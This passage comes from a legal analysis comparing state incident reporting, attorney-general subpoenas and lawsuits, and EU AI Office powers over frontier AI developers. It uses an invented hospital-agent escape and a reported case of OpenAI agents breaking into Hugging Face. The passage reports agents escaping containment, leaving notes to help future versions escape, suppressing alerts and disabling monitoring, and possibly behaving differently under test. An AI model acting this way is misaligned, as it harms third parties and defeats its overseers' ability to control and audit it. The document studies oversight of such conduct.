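The Financial Services Law gives DFS general powers to investigate and issue subpoenas, but it is doubtful that these powers cover AI developers. That law mainly covers financial products and services and the companies that provide them, such as banks and insurers, and training a frontier model doesn't make a company a financial services provider. The legislature put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law and didn't state that the superintendent's investigative powers apply to it. Section 1424 preserves rights and remedies under existing law but doesn't extend them.

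DFS could argue that the legislature deliberately chose an experienced regulator, and that the superintendent's usual powers apply to any law the department administers. The office must also hold a hearing before it imposes a registration penalty, which suggests that it can gather some evidence. But the legislature required that hearing only for a narrow set of violations and left other penalties to the attorney general. If DFS sent a subpoena about the hospital incident, the developer would have a good argument that a court should cancel it. No court has decided the question, since the act is not yet in force.

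Some lawyers expect DFS to be demanding anyway. A National Law Review article on the act before its March amendments predicted detailed document requests and possibly consent orders requiring operational changes, based on the department's aggressive enforcement of its cybersecurity regulation for financial institutions. That record is good evidence of how DFS likes to work, but the department has clear authority over those institutions, and the amended act doesn't give it the same authority over AI developers. A developer might still cooperate, especially if it sells to banks and doesn't want a dispute with their regulator.

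If the agent had entered a bank's network instead of a hospital's, DFS could use its ordinary powers to question the bank. DFS has already told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new models may require them to update their risk assessments, as Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reported. The bank's records would show what the agent did inside its network, but probably not why the agent left the developer's network.

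### Illinois puts the attorney general on the address line

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026)). The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). It is now Public Act 104-0538. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York. No other state appears to have enacted one since.

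Many of the Illinois law's main duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Incident reporting and registration requirements apply from the start of 2027, but the duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins a year later. If an incident occurred at a hospital in February 2027, Illinois could penalise a large developer for failing to report it, but probably not for breaking its own safety framework.

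Developers must send each report to the attorney general as well as to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. This removes the referral step that California's system depends on. Lawyers who can sue the developer should have the report within 72 hours.

That limit is also slightly firmer than New York's, which has two possible starting points. A developer that spent two weeks deciding whether it had lost control of the hospital agent might argue in New York that the time limit began only when it decided. Illinois's limit begins once the developer has enough facts.

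After that, the Illinois law looks much like California's. The emergency agency and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the same kinds of recipients, after considering the same risks. The frontier AI provisions don't authorise either office to demand more information. Illinois copied New York's disclosure statement, contacts, fees and $1,000-a-day penalty, and requires yearly renewal, but it didn't copy New York's broad rulemaking power. The emergency agency can decide what goes on the registration form, so it could try adding a question about incidents. That question would face the same objection as in New York, and the agency wouldn't have section 1429 as an alternative.

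Employees might supply some of the missing detail. The Illinois act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose certain problems to the agency or the attorney general. They can use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. To be protected, however, an engineer who knew why the hospital agent escaped would need reasonable cause to believe that the developer had violated the act, or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An incomplete explanation of two injuries might not meet either test.

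Illinois copied California's need-to-know limit on the summaries of internal-use risk, and the state's power to share reports covers only those about critical safety incidents. The limit applies to both offices, so the attorney general's staff can apparently see a summary if they need it. It is much less clear that either office could send one to the federal government. New York expressly allows its office to share the summaries, so Arnold and Llerena's criticism of such limits doesn't apply there.

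Under one provision, Illinois could eventually receive less information than either of the other states. The emergency agency must designate federal rules that are equivalent to its own, including on independent audits. A developer that opts into those rules and follows them counts as complying with the entire Illinois act, and it doesn't have to send the state copies of its incident reports. As in California, there is no comprehensive federal AI law to designate yet. Local governments couldn't require the reports instead, because the act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

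### What the yearly audit adds

The audit is the main thing Illinois has that California and New York lack. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

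This is a stronger right of access than outside investigators had after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI decided which dates and subjects they could examine. But the purpose of the Illinois audit is to check whether the developer complied with section 10 of the act, which covers its safety framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

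The audit could still cover an incident indirectly, since the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Suppose the hospital incident happened in 2028, and the developer had promised in its framework to suspend an agent within an hour of losing control of it. The auditor could compare that promise with the six hours that the hospital's systems were down, and would have to describe any material deviation and the reason for it. An incident in February 2027 might not be examined at all, because Illinois would not yet require developers to follow their frameworks.

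The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. If either office asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

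The legislature seems to have expected that the state might sometimes obtain more. It exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from the public records law, in case they "come into the possession" of the agency or the attorney general. The act doesn't provide a way to get them, so the state would need the developer's consent or a power under another law. It also doesn't let the state order an extra audit after an incident, so the emergency agency might have to wait most of a year to read about a problem in the hospital developer's controls.

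### The hospital report in each state

The hospital's location makes little difference to where the developer must report. New York's act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and the Illinois reporting section has no geographic limit. If the model was generally available nationwide, the developer could have to report an incident at an Ohio hospital to all three states. A developer that learned the full facts on 9 February 2027 would have until 12 February to report to New York and Illinois, and until 24 February to report to California.

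The table compares the express powers each state would have, leaving aside older laws.

| After the hospital report | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attorney general see it? | If Cal OES sends it | If the DFS office sends it, which it must consider | Yes, directly from the developer |
| Can the agency compel an answer? | No | Not yet; a rule could probably require written information | No |
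| Can it share the developer's internal-use summaries? | No express power | Yes, with other governmental entities | No express power |
| Can it make rules about reporting? | Only to designate federal substitutes | Yes, including on post-incident information | No general power |
| Does an outside auditor check the developer? | No | No | Yearly from 2028, but not because of an incident |
| Can the agency impose a penalty itself? | No | $1,000 a day for registration failures | $1,000 a day for registration failures |
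| Can it order a fix or take the model offline? | No | No | No |

Suppose the developer files on time in both states, then declines to say how the agent escaped. An official in New York could call the registered contact, send the report and the earlier risk summary to the attorney general, and alert the state's health department. If the office had already made a rule on post-incident information, the developer would also owe it a written explanation. An official at the Illinois emergency agency could call the contact and share the incident report with other state agencies, but would have no express power to demand an explanation. The Illinois attorney general would already have the report and could look for a violation of the act or of an older law.

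## What can attorneys general do?

The three state laws rely on the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, to sue for fines when developers break the laws' main duties. The laws give attorneys general no new way to find out what happened in an incident, so they have to gather evidence with their existing powers, which are considerable. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama and California sent OpenAI investigative subpoenas, and California later sued the company for misleading and endangering the public.

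### Fines under the frontier AI laws

In California, only the attorney general can sue to fine a large developer for violating SB 53. The fine can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies if the developer fails to report a critical safety incident, fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to follow its own safety framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or that framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for those that don't.

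New York's fines will cover similar violations, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois's attorney general will enforce that state's act, but large developers there won't have to follow a safety framework until 2028.

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. A court's finding that a company had concealed an incident might hurt the company more than the fine.

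The developer in the hospital example reported on time, so the attorney general would probably look at whether it had followed its safety framework, whose wording the developer chooses. If the developer had committed to giving maintenance agents no access to outside networks, the escape would be some evidence of a violation. If it had promised only "appropriate" precautions, a violation would be much harder to prove.

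One early accusation of this kind didn't involve an incident. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its framework. No public SB 53 case appears to have followed.

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but usually can't tell whether its engineers followed it. Investigators also need enough technical knowledge to understand the records they obtain. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) describes California Attorney General Rob Bonta's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". New York's attorney general has created an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act. The added staff should help both offices,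 but SB 53 doesn't entitle California's new staff to see more than developers already have to submit or publish.

### How a California investigative subpoena works

California's attorney general can demand documents and testimony without suing anyone or asking a judge first. The power comes from Government Code section 11180 and the sections that follow it. It is doubtful whether those sections cover Cal OES, but they clearly cover the attorney general, who heads the state's Department of Justice. If Cal OES referred the hospital report to him, he could proceed as follows:

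1. The attorney general opens an investigation into a possible violation of law or another subject within his department's jurisdiction. He doesn't need an incident report to do this. A news article would be enough.
2. He signs a subpoena, or a deputy with delegated authority signs it for him. It can require the developer to produce records or send someone to testify under oath. He can also send written questions.
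3. The developer's lawyers will usually try to negotiate over the dates, the employees whose files they must search and the order in which they hand over material.
4. If the negotiations fail, the developer can refuse to comply with some or all of the subpoena. The attorney general must then petition the superior court in the county where he is conducting the investigation.
5. The court orders the developer to explain its refusal. If the judge finds the subpoena valid, the developer receives an order to comply by a certain date.
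6. If the developer disobeys that order, the judge can punish it for contempt of court.

The relevance test in step 5 favours the state. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), a case about subpoenas from the attorney general, the California Supreme Court required that the department have authority to make the inquiry, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be "reasonably relevant". The attorney general may investigate on a suspicion, or simply to check that the company is complying, without having to show that it probably broke the law.

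A demand for the hospital agent's logs, its instructions and any records of earlier escapes would easily meet that test. A demand for every document about every model the company had ever trained probably would not, and a judge could narrow it.

The developer could also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. This exception could matter a great deal after an AI incident, because companies often ask lawyers to run their internal investigations. The logs would not become privileged just because a lawyer had read them, but a lawyer's memo on the causes of the escape might be privileged.

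Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse a subpoena. With some exceptions, the Government Code makes it a crime for investigators to reveal confidential business information they obtain by subpoena. The attorney general may use the material in court and share it with federal prosecutors or prosecutors in other states who agree to keep it confidential. He can therefore share a developer's subpoenaed logs with another state's attorney general more freely than Cal OES can share the original incident report.

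A subpoena mostly produces records that already exist. It doesn't clearly let investigators rerun the hospital model to see whether it would escape again. After filing a lawsuit, the attorney general can ask to inspect and test the developer's systems under the ordinary rules for gathering evidence, though the developer can object to those requests too.

The attorneys general of New York and Illinois can both demand information. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business, and conduct that affects more than one person can count as repeated. Illinois's consumer fraud law lets its attorney general demand sworn written answers if he believes an investigation is in the public interest. Under the new Illinois law, he should receive the hospital report within 72 hours, so he could send his first questions that week.

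### How states responded to the Hugging Face break-in

On 3 August 2026, 13 days after OpenAI announced its involvement, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general sent a letter to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. This was the first joint action by the states, and none of the 15 attorneys general came from a state with a frontier AI law. The group included the attorneys general of Alabama, Florida, Montana, Pennsylvania and Texas.

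They wrote that they based their account on "public reporting". Their sources included articles by Reuters and the BBC, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's announcement. From these they concluded that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of the break-in, the unreleased model, the company's internal investigation, any earlier intrusions by its agents and any recommendations for more safeguards. They also asked it to preserve notes that, according to Reuters, an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints.

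A company that destroys relevant evidence after receiving a preservation letter risks sanctions if the dispute reaches court, as the attorneys general reminded Altman. The letter doesn't require the company to hand anything over. It was probably the most useful early step open to the attorneys general, because companies don't usually keep very large amounts of data indefinitely. The attorneys general quoted a Reuters report that OpenAI's model tests produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with it.

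In the letter, the attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and asked it to stop all internal evaluations in which it prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. OpenAI was free to decline the request, since only a court could have ordered it to stop. A complete halt could also reduce safety, because developers use these evaluations to learn what their models can do before releasing them. A requirement to run the tests on machines with no route to the internet would address the danger more directly.

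On 24 August, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall followed the state's earlier request with a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). He called the incident an "AI lab leak". OpenAI published its full technical report two days later, though it had probably been preparing it before the subpoena arrived.

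Marshall asked for "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information", a very broad request that OpenAI could try to narrow. OpenAI could also argue that an internal test and an attack on a company based in New York had too little to do with consumers in Alabama. Marshall could reply that OpenAI sells its products to Alabamians and makes promises to them about safety.

California acted more slowly, at least in public. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico, Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He had announced a formal investigation by early September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) disclosed a subpoena that the office served on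 30 September, 71 days after OpenAI's announcement. By then OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators had all published detailed reports, so Bonta's lawyers could ask much more precise questions than Marshall's could in August.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites in its caption two laws that are not specific to AI: the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provisions of the Civil Code.

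Neither the complaint's caption nor its opening paragraphs mention SB 53. Boone's account of the suit and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) don't mention it either. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and courts let plaintiffs rely on a violation of almost any other law to show that a practice is unlawful. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can also order a company to stop an unlawful practice, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

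Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" on safety would fit that approach. Such a failure would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of the framework that OpenAI has to publish and follow. Otherwise, he would need another legal basis. A claim that OpenAI failed to report the incident would be harder to make, because Cal OES had already told lawmakers that the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

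#### Deception and danger

For the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. He says the company actually deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models that it knew were dangerous, tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had got out in the weeks before the attack. An attorney general suing under the Unfair Competition Law must identify statements that were likely to mislead people, but doesn't have to prove that any particular customer relied on them or lost money. OpenAI may argue that its general descriptions of safety practices were accurate or too vague to be misleading.

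The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers everyone with a computer connected to the internet. Under California law, a public nuisance interferes with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are pollution and blocked roads, but courts have extended the idea. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier to pay into a fund to remove it from houses. The plaintiffs had to show that the companies knew of the danger, so Bonta's case would be stronger if OpenAI ignored the warning signs than if it missed them.

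A court might also doubt that a single break-in that has already ended is a nuisance it still needs to stop. Bonta argues that the break-in was part of a pattern. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports his allegation that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a site for sharing software, in May and June. The site's administrators suspended new registrations for several days in May and removed more than 500 packages. Bonta also alleges that agents made about 17,000 edits to DseWiki and gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

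In a more recent example, according to the complaint in Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that is correct, OpenAI had not fully solved the problem more than two months after the break-in.

#### What the state wants from the court

Bonta is asking for orders that would require OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. Xinhua reports that he also wants the company to return money or property it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

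The penalty for each violation is small compared with SB 53's $1 million maximum, but 400 violations would be enough to reach that amount, and a case can involve many more. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties after the trial judge counted each misleading communication as a violation. It is hard to predict how a court would count violations by OpenAI. It might count each misleading statement, each customer who saw one, or something else, and it has discretion over the amount of the penalty.

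Court orders matter more than money for preventing another incident. OpenAI said publicly in August that it was creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. A court could make promises like these binding and punish the company for breaking them. None of the state frontier AI laws provides this "order a fix" step. But SB 53 has no technical standard for the judge to consult, so the judge would have to decide what isolation and monitoring are adequate.

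#### Did the subpoenas work?

According to the complaint, OpenAI cooperated poorly. Bonta says the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected security incidents. He also accuses it of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigations.

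Yet in response to the investigation, OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. The state apparently learned of more than 50 others by asking, although it still doesn't know much about them.

Bonta's description of OpenAI's response is one side of a dispute. He sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and large companies often need longer than that to produce all their documents. But OpenAI had already collected much of the material for its own report and for the outside investigators, so a response that consisted largely of public documents is harder to excuse. Neither the complaint's opening paragraphs nor the press accounts mention a petition to enforce the subpoenas. Now that he has sued, Bonta can seek the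 same evidence through pretrial discovery.

#### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office. In the statement Boone reports, he doesn't address the 80 incidents.

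His first point has some support. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar intrusions by their own models. Johnson cites testimony to Congress, from groups including METR, that many frontier AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. But weak controls at other companies don't rebut the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI said about its own controls. They might help OpenAI more against the claim that its practices were unfair.

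The complaint appears to be the latest major filing, and no judge seems to have ruled on its allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer may not be due until mid-December or later. Bonta has continued to make his case in public. He wrote in his newsletter of 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

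Rulings in other states could affect the case before it reaches trial, although they wouldn't bind a California judge. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and vulnerable adults. Florida's Attorney General, for example, sued in June under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices, called ChatGPT a public nuisance, and sought to hold Altman personally liable. These cases involve a product that people were using, not an experiment that escaped, but the courts will have to decide some of the same questions about how far nuisance law extends to AI.

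### The 2025 agreement between California and OpenAI

Bonta has some additional leverage over OpenAI because of an agreement from the year before the break-in. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business that develops its models. State attorneys general supervise charities, so when OpenAI wanted to restructure the business in 2025, it had to satisfy Bonta that it would protect the charity's assets and purpose.

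California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding in October 2025. Bonta said that after investigating for a year and a half, he had "secured concessions" under which OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

Shopifreaks describes OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware, where the company is incorporated, as binding. It says the agreement includes security commitments and an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. Under the terms, the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board and can halt a model's release or require the company to take safety measures.

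This lets Bonta question OpenAI in ways that he couldn't question another developer. He can ask whether the committee reviewed the security of the July tests, what it knew about the earlier escapes and whether managers followed its instructions. If OpenAI did not give the committee the role it had promised, the state could try to enforce the agreement without proving deception or a public nuisance. Bonta also still has authority over the Foundation as a charity. He named it as a defendant in the November suit, although the complaint's opening paragraphs don't mention the memorandum.

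The agreement has limits. The committee's strongest power is to stop a release, but the agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Its members are directors of OpenAI's own foundation, so they are less independent than a government inspector would be. A dispute over the memorandum could also go to court and take months to resolve. Most developers are ordinary companies with no controlling charity, so Bonta would have no comparable opportunity to obtain such promises from them.

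Timing also helped. OpenAI wanted to complete its restructuring in 2025, so it had a strong reason to make concessions to the state. After an incident, a developer usually wants the state to leave it alone, so an attorney general has to compel cooperation, which takes longer and may produce less.

### Would an incident report have made a difference?

Attorneys general opened investigations, issued subpoenas and filed a major lawsuit without any known incident report under SB 53. A report about the July attack alone would probably not have helped them much. If the incident had qualified and the deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, the company would have had until 4 August to tell Cal OES. By then OpenAI had announced the incident publicly, and the 15 attorneys general had sent their letter. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired two days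 after the announcement, and either report could have contained less than the announcement.

Earlier reports might have been much more useful, because questions could still have prevented harm. If OpenAI had reported its agents' unauthorised internet access in late May to an authority with power to ask questions, that authority might have asked, before OpenAI ran the July tests, how agents were getting out. The authority might not have understood the danger or acted in time, given that OpenAI's own leaders apparently didn't.

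California law probably didn't require such a report, because nobody had been hurt and the deception test is hard to meet. The same is probably true of many others among the 80 incidents. An attorney general can subpoena information about these incidents, but first has to suspect that they happened.

In this case the suspicion came from the victim, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and published its findings before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. A smaller company might never have worked out that an AI system was responsible, or might have kept quiet to protect its reputation. The attorneys general would then have had no news reports to cite in their letter, and might not have investigated at all.

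The general powers were also slow. California filed its suit 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, and a final judgment could be years away. An attorney general can move faster in an emergency by asking for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. The accounts of California's suit don't mention one. A judge would want evidence of immediate harm, which the state would struggle to provide if the developer had not yet answered its questions.

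The same powers could apply to the hospital incident, which, unlike the Hugging Face break-in, involved injuries and would lead to an official report. The table shows what the California attorney general could do if Cal OES sent him that report.

| Legal basis | What he would have to show | What a court could order | How well it fits the hospital incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A large developer failed to report, made a false statement or broke its own framework | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | Poorly, unless the escape exposed a broken promise in the framework |
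| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Changes in conduct, return of money, and up to $2,500 per violation | Depends largely on what the developer had said about its agents and how carelessly it ran them |
| Public nuisance | Interference with a right shared by a community or many people | An end to the nuisance, possibly at great expense | Better if similar agents are still running than if the danger ended with this one |

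He would probably start by subpoenaing the agent's logs and instructions. If they showed that the developer was still running similar agents with the same fault, he would have a good reason to ask a judge for an immediate order. None of these routes would do much for the two injured patients. The Unfair Competition Law can return money that a company took from people, but it doesn't compensate them for injuries, so the patients would have to bring their own lawsuits.

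## What can the EU's AI Office do to a model developer?

The AI Office can do most of what the American agencies can't. It can compel a developer to answer questions, test the model, require a fix and order the model off the EU market without going to court first. Its parent body, the European Commission, can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, the office appeared to have used only its power to ask questions, and lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer has never released.

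Article 88 of the AI Act, in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, gives the Commission exclusive authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers but can't use them themselves.

### What the office learns from a report

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" without undue delay. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

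The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more specific. Suppose the hospital in the invented report is in Belgium, and the developer has signed the code and offers the same model to customers in the EU. The developer's six sentences won't be enough. Besides the chain of events and the root cause, the code's safety and security chapter requires the dates of the incident, the harm, the people affected and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The root-cause analysis must cover the inputs that led to the harmful behaviour and any safeguards that failed. The developer must also describe related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses. It can say that it doesn't know something yet, but it must keep investigating.

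Signatories also have to look for incidents, for example by reviewing news reports and making it easy for users to report problems. A serious incident can require them to revise the model report, in which they explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. If the hospital developer had written in its report that its agents were very unlikely to escape, it would have to reconsider that claim.

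The code is voluntary. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it by May, and Meta was the most prominent developer that hadn't. A developer that hasn't signed must still report under Article 55, but the Act doesn't set a deadline in days or list what the report must contain. The developer also has to show by other means that it complies. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other developers to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

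After an incident, the main difference between signatories of the code and other developers is that a signatory should send the office most of the basic facts without being asked. The office has the same legal powers over both, although the Commission must take code commitments into account when it sets a fine. Breaking the code isn't automatically a breach of the AI Act, but a signatory that broke it would lose its easiest way of proving compliance.

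### From a conversation to a recall

The main powers are in four articles. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* pages have the current text. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), called the procedural regulation here, adds rules on how the Commission uses these powers. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In the table, "fine" means a fine of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

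| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What the developer must do | Penalty for refusing or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | The office wants to talk before using a formal power | AI Office | Discuss its tests and safeguards | None specific to the dialogue |
| Information request (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs it for its work | Commission | Supply it by the deadline | Fine |
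| Evaluation (Article 92) | Earlier answers were insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk | AI Office, after consulting member states; the Commission requests access | Give access to the model | Fine |
| Safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk | Commission | Put the safeguards in place | Fine |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Commission | Limit or end the model's availability | Fine |
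| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The developer offers them during a dialogue | Commission | Keep its promises | The Commission can reopen the case |
| Interim measures (procedural regulation) | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent infringement | Commission | Obey the decision | Article 101 doesn't mention them |

### Asking questions

The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, but it doesn't have to. An invitation to one restarts the five-year period in which the Commission may fine the developer. Repeated restarts can't usually extend that period beyond ten years.

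An information request is much stronger. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn the developer about fines. The developer "shall supply" the information, and it remains responsible for any errors even if its lawyers send the answer. The Commission can make a request if it needs the information to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act, even if it doesn't suspect an infringement.

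That test is easy to meet in the hospital case. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission could therefore ask for the agent's logs and instructions, records of earlier escapes and the developer's own risk assessment. It probably couldn't use Article 91 to ask whether the developer planned to compensate the two patients.

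Article 55 also gives the AI Office a legal standard for judging a developer's precautions. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can ask whether a developer followed its own safety framework, while the AI Office can also ask whether the framework was good enough.

The Article 91 power covers only the developer, so the Commission couldn't use it to demand the hospital's records. It also doesn't authorise officials to enter offices or question engineers under oath. An engineer who wanted to talk could use the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool, which had launched by the time enforcement started, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

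Legal privilege may protect less in the EU than in California. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers were not protected. If the courts applied the same rule to the AI Act, the hospital developer might have to hand over its in-house lawyers' memo on the causes of the escape.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It gave the AI Office product-safety powers over many AI systems that developers build on their own models, including the power to enter business premises in the EU and question staff. An AI system here means the product around a model. The new powers might cover the hospital agent if the developer had put it into service in the EU. The regulation did not change the main powers over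 models.

### Testing the model

The AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's answers to an information request aren't sufficient to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk "at Union level", roughly a danger from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU. Article 92 gives a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel that advises the office, as a particular reason to investigate such a risk, but not the only one. The office could therefore start without an alert and before the developer had answered any questions, although Christoph describes this second route as depending on an alert. Before evaluating a model, the office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

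The procedural regulation lets the Commission request the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for evaluators to have every level of access that the developer's employees have, including the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for the developer to learn what the tests were and prepare the model for them.

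After the hospital incident, evaluators could rebuild the maintenance task in an isolated environment, run the agent many times and count how often it escaped. They could then change its instructions or permissions to see how each change affected that count. A California subpoena doesn't clearly allow this kind of experiment. The evaluators might still fail to reproduce the escape, especially if the developer had changed the model since February or if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

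The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. They would be in a stronger position than the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, because the Commission sets the purpose of the evaluation and the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede it.

The Commission could have difficulty finding independent experts. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and many people who can investigate a frontier model have recently worked with a frontier developer. The developer can also object to an expert in writing. The Commission could probably act fastest by appointing members of the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, because it can do so without an open call.

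### Requiring a fix

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a developer. The word sounds mild, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

The article is oddly drafted. Its first clause covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on matters such as documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk and incident reporting. The second clause lets the Commission request specific safeguards, but only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. The third clause, on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, doesn't mention an evaluation.

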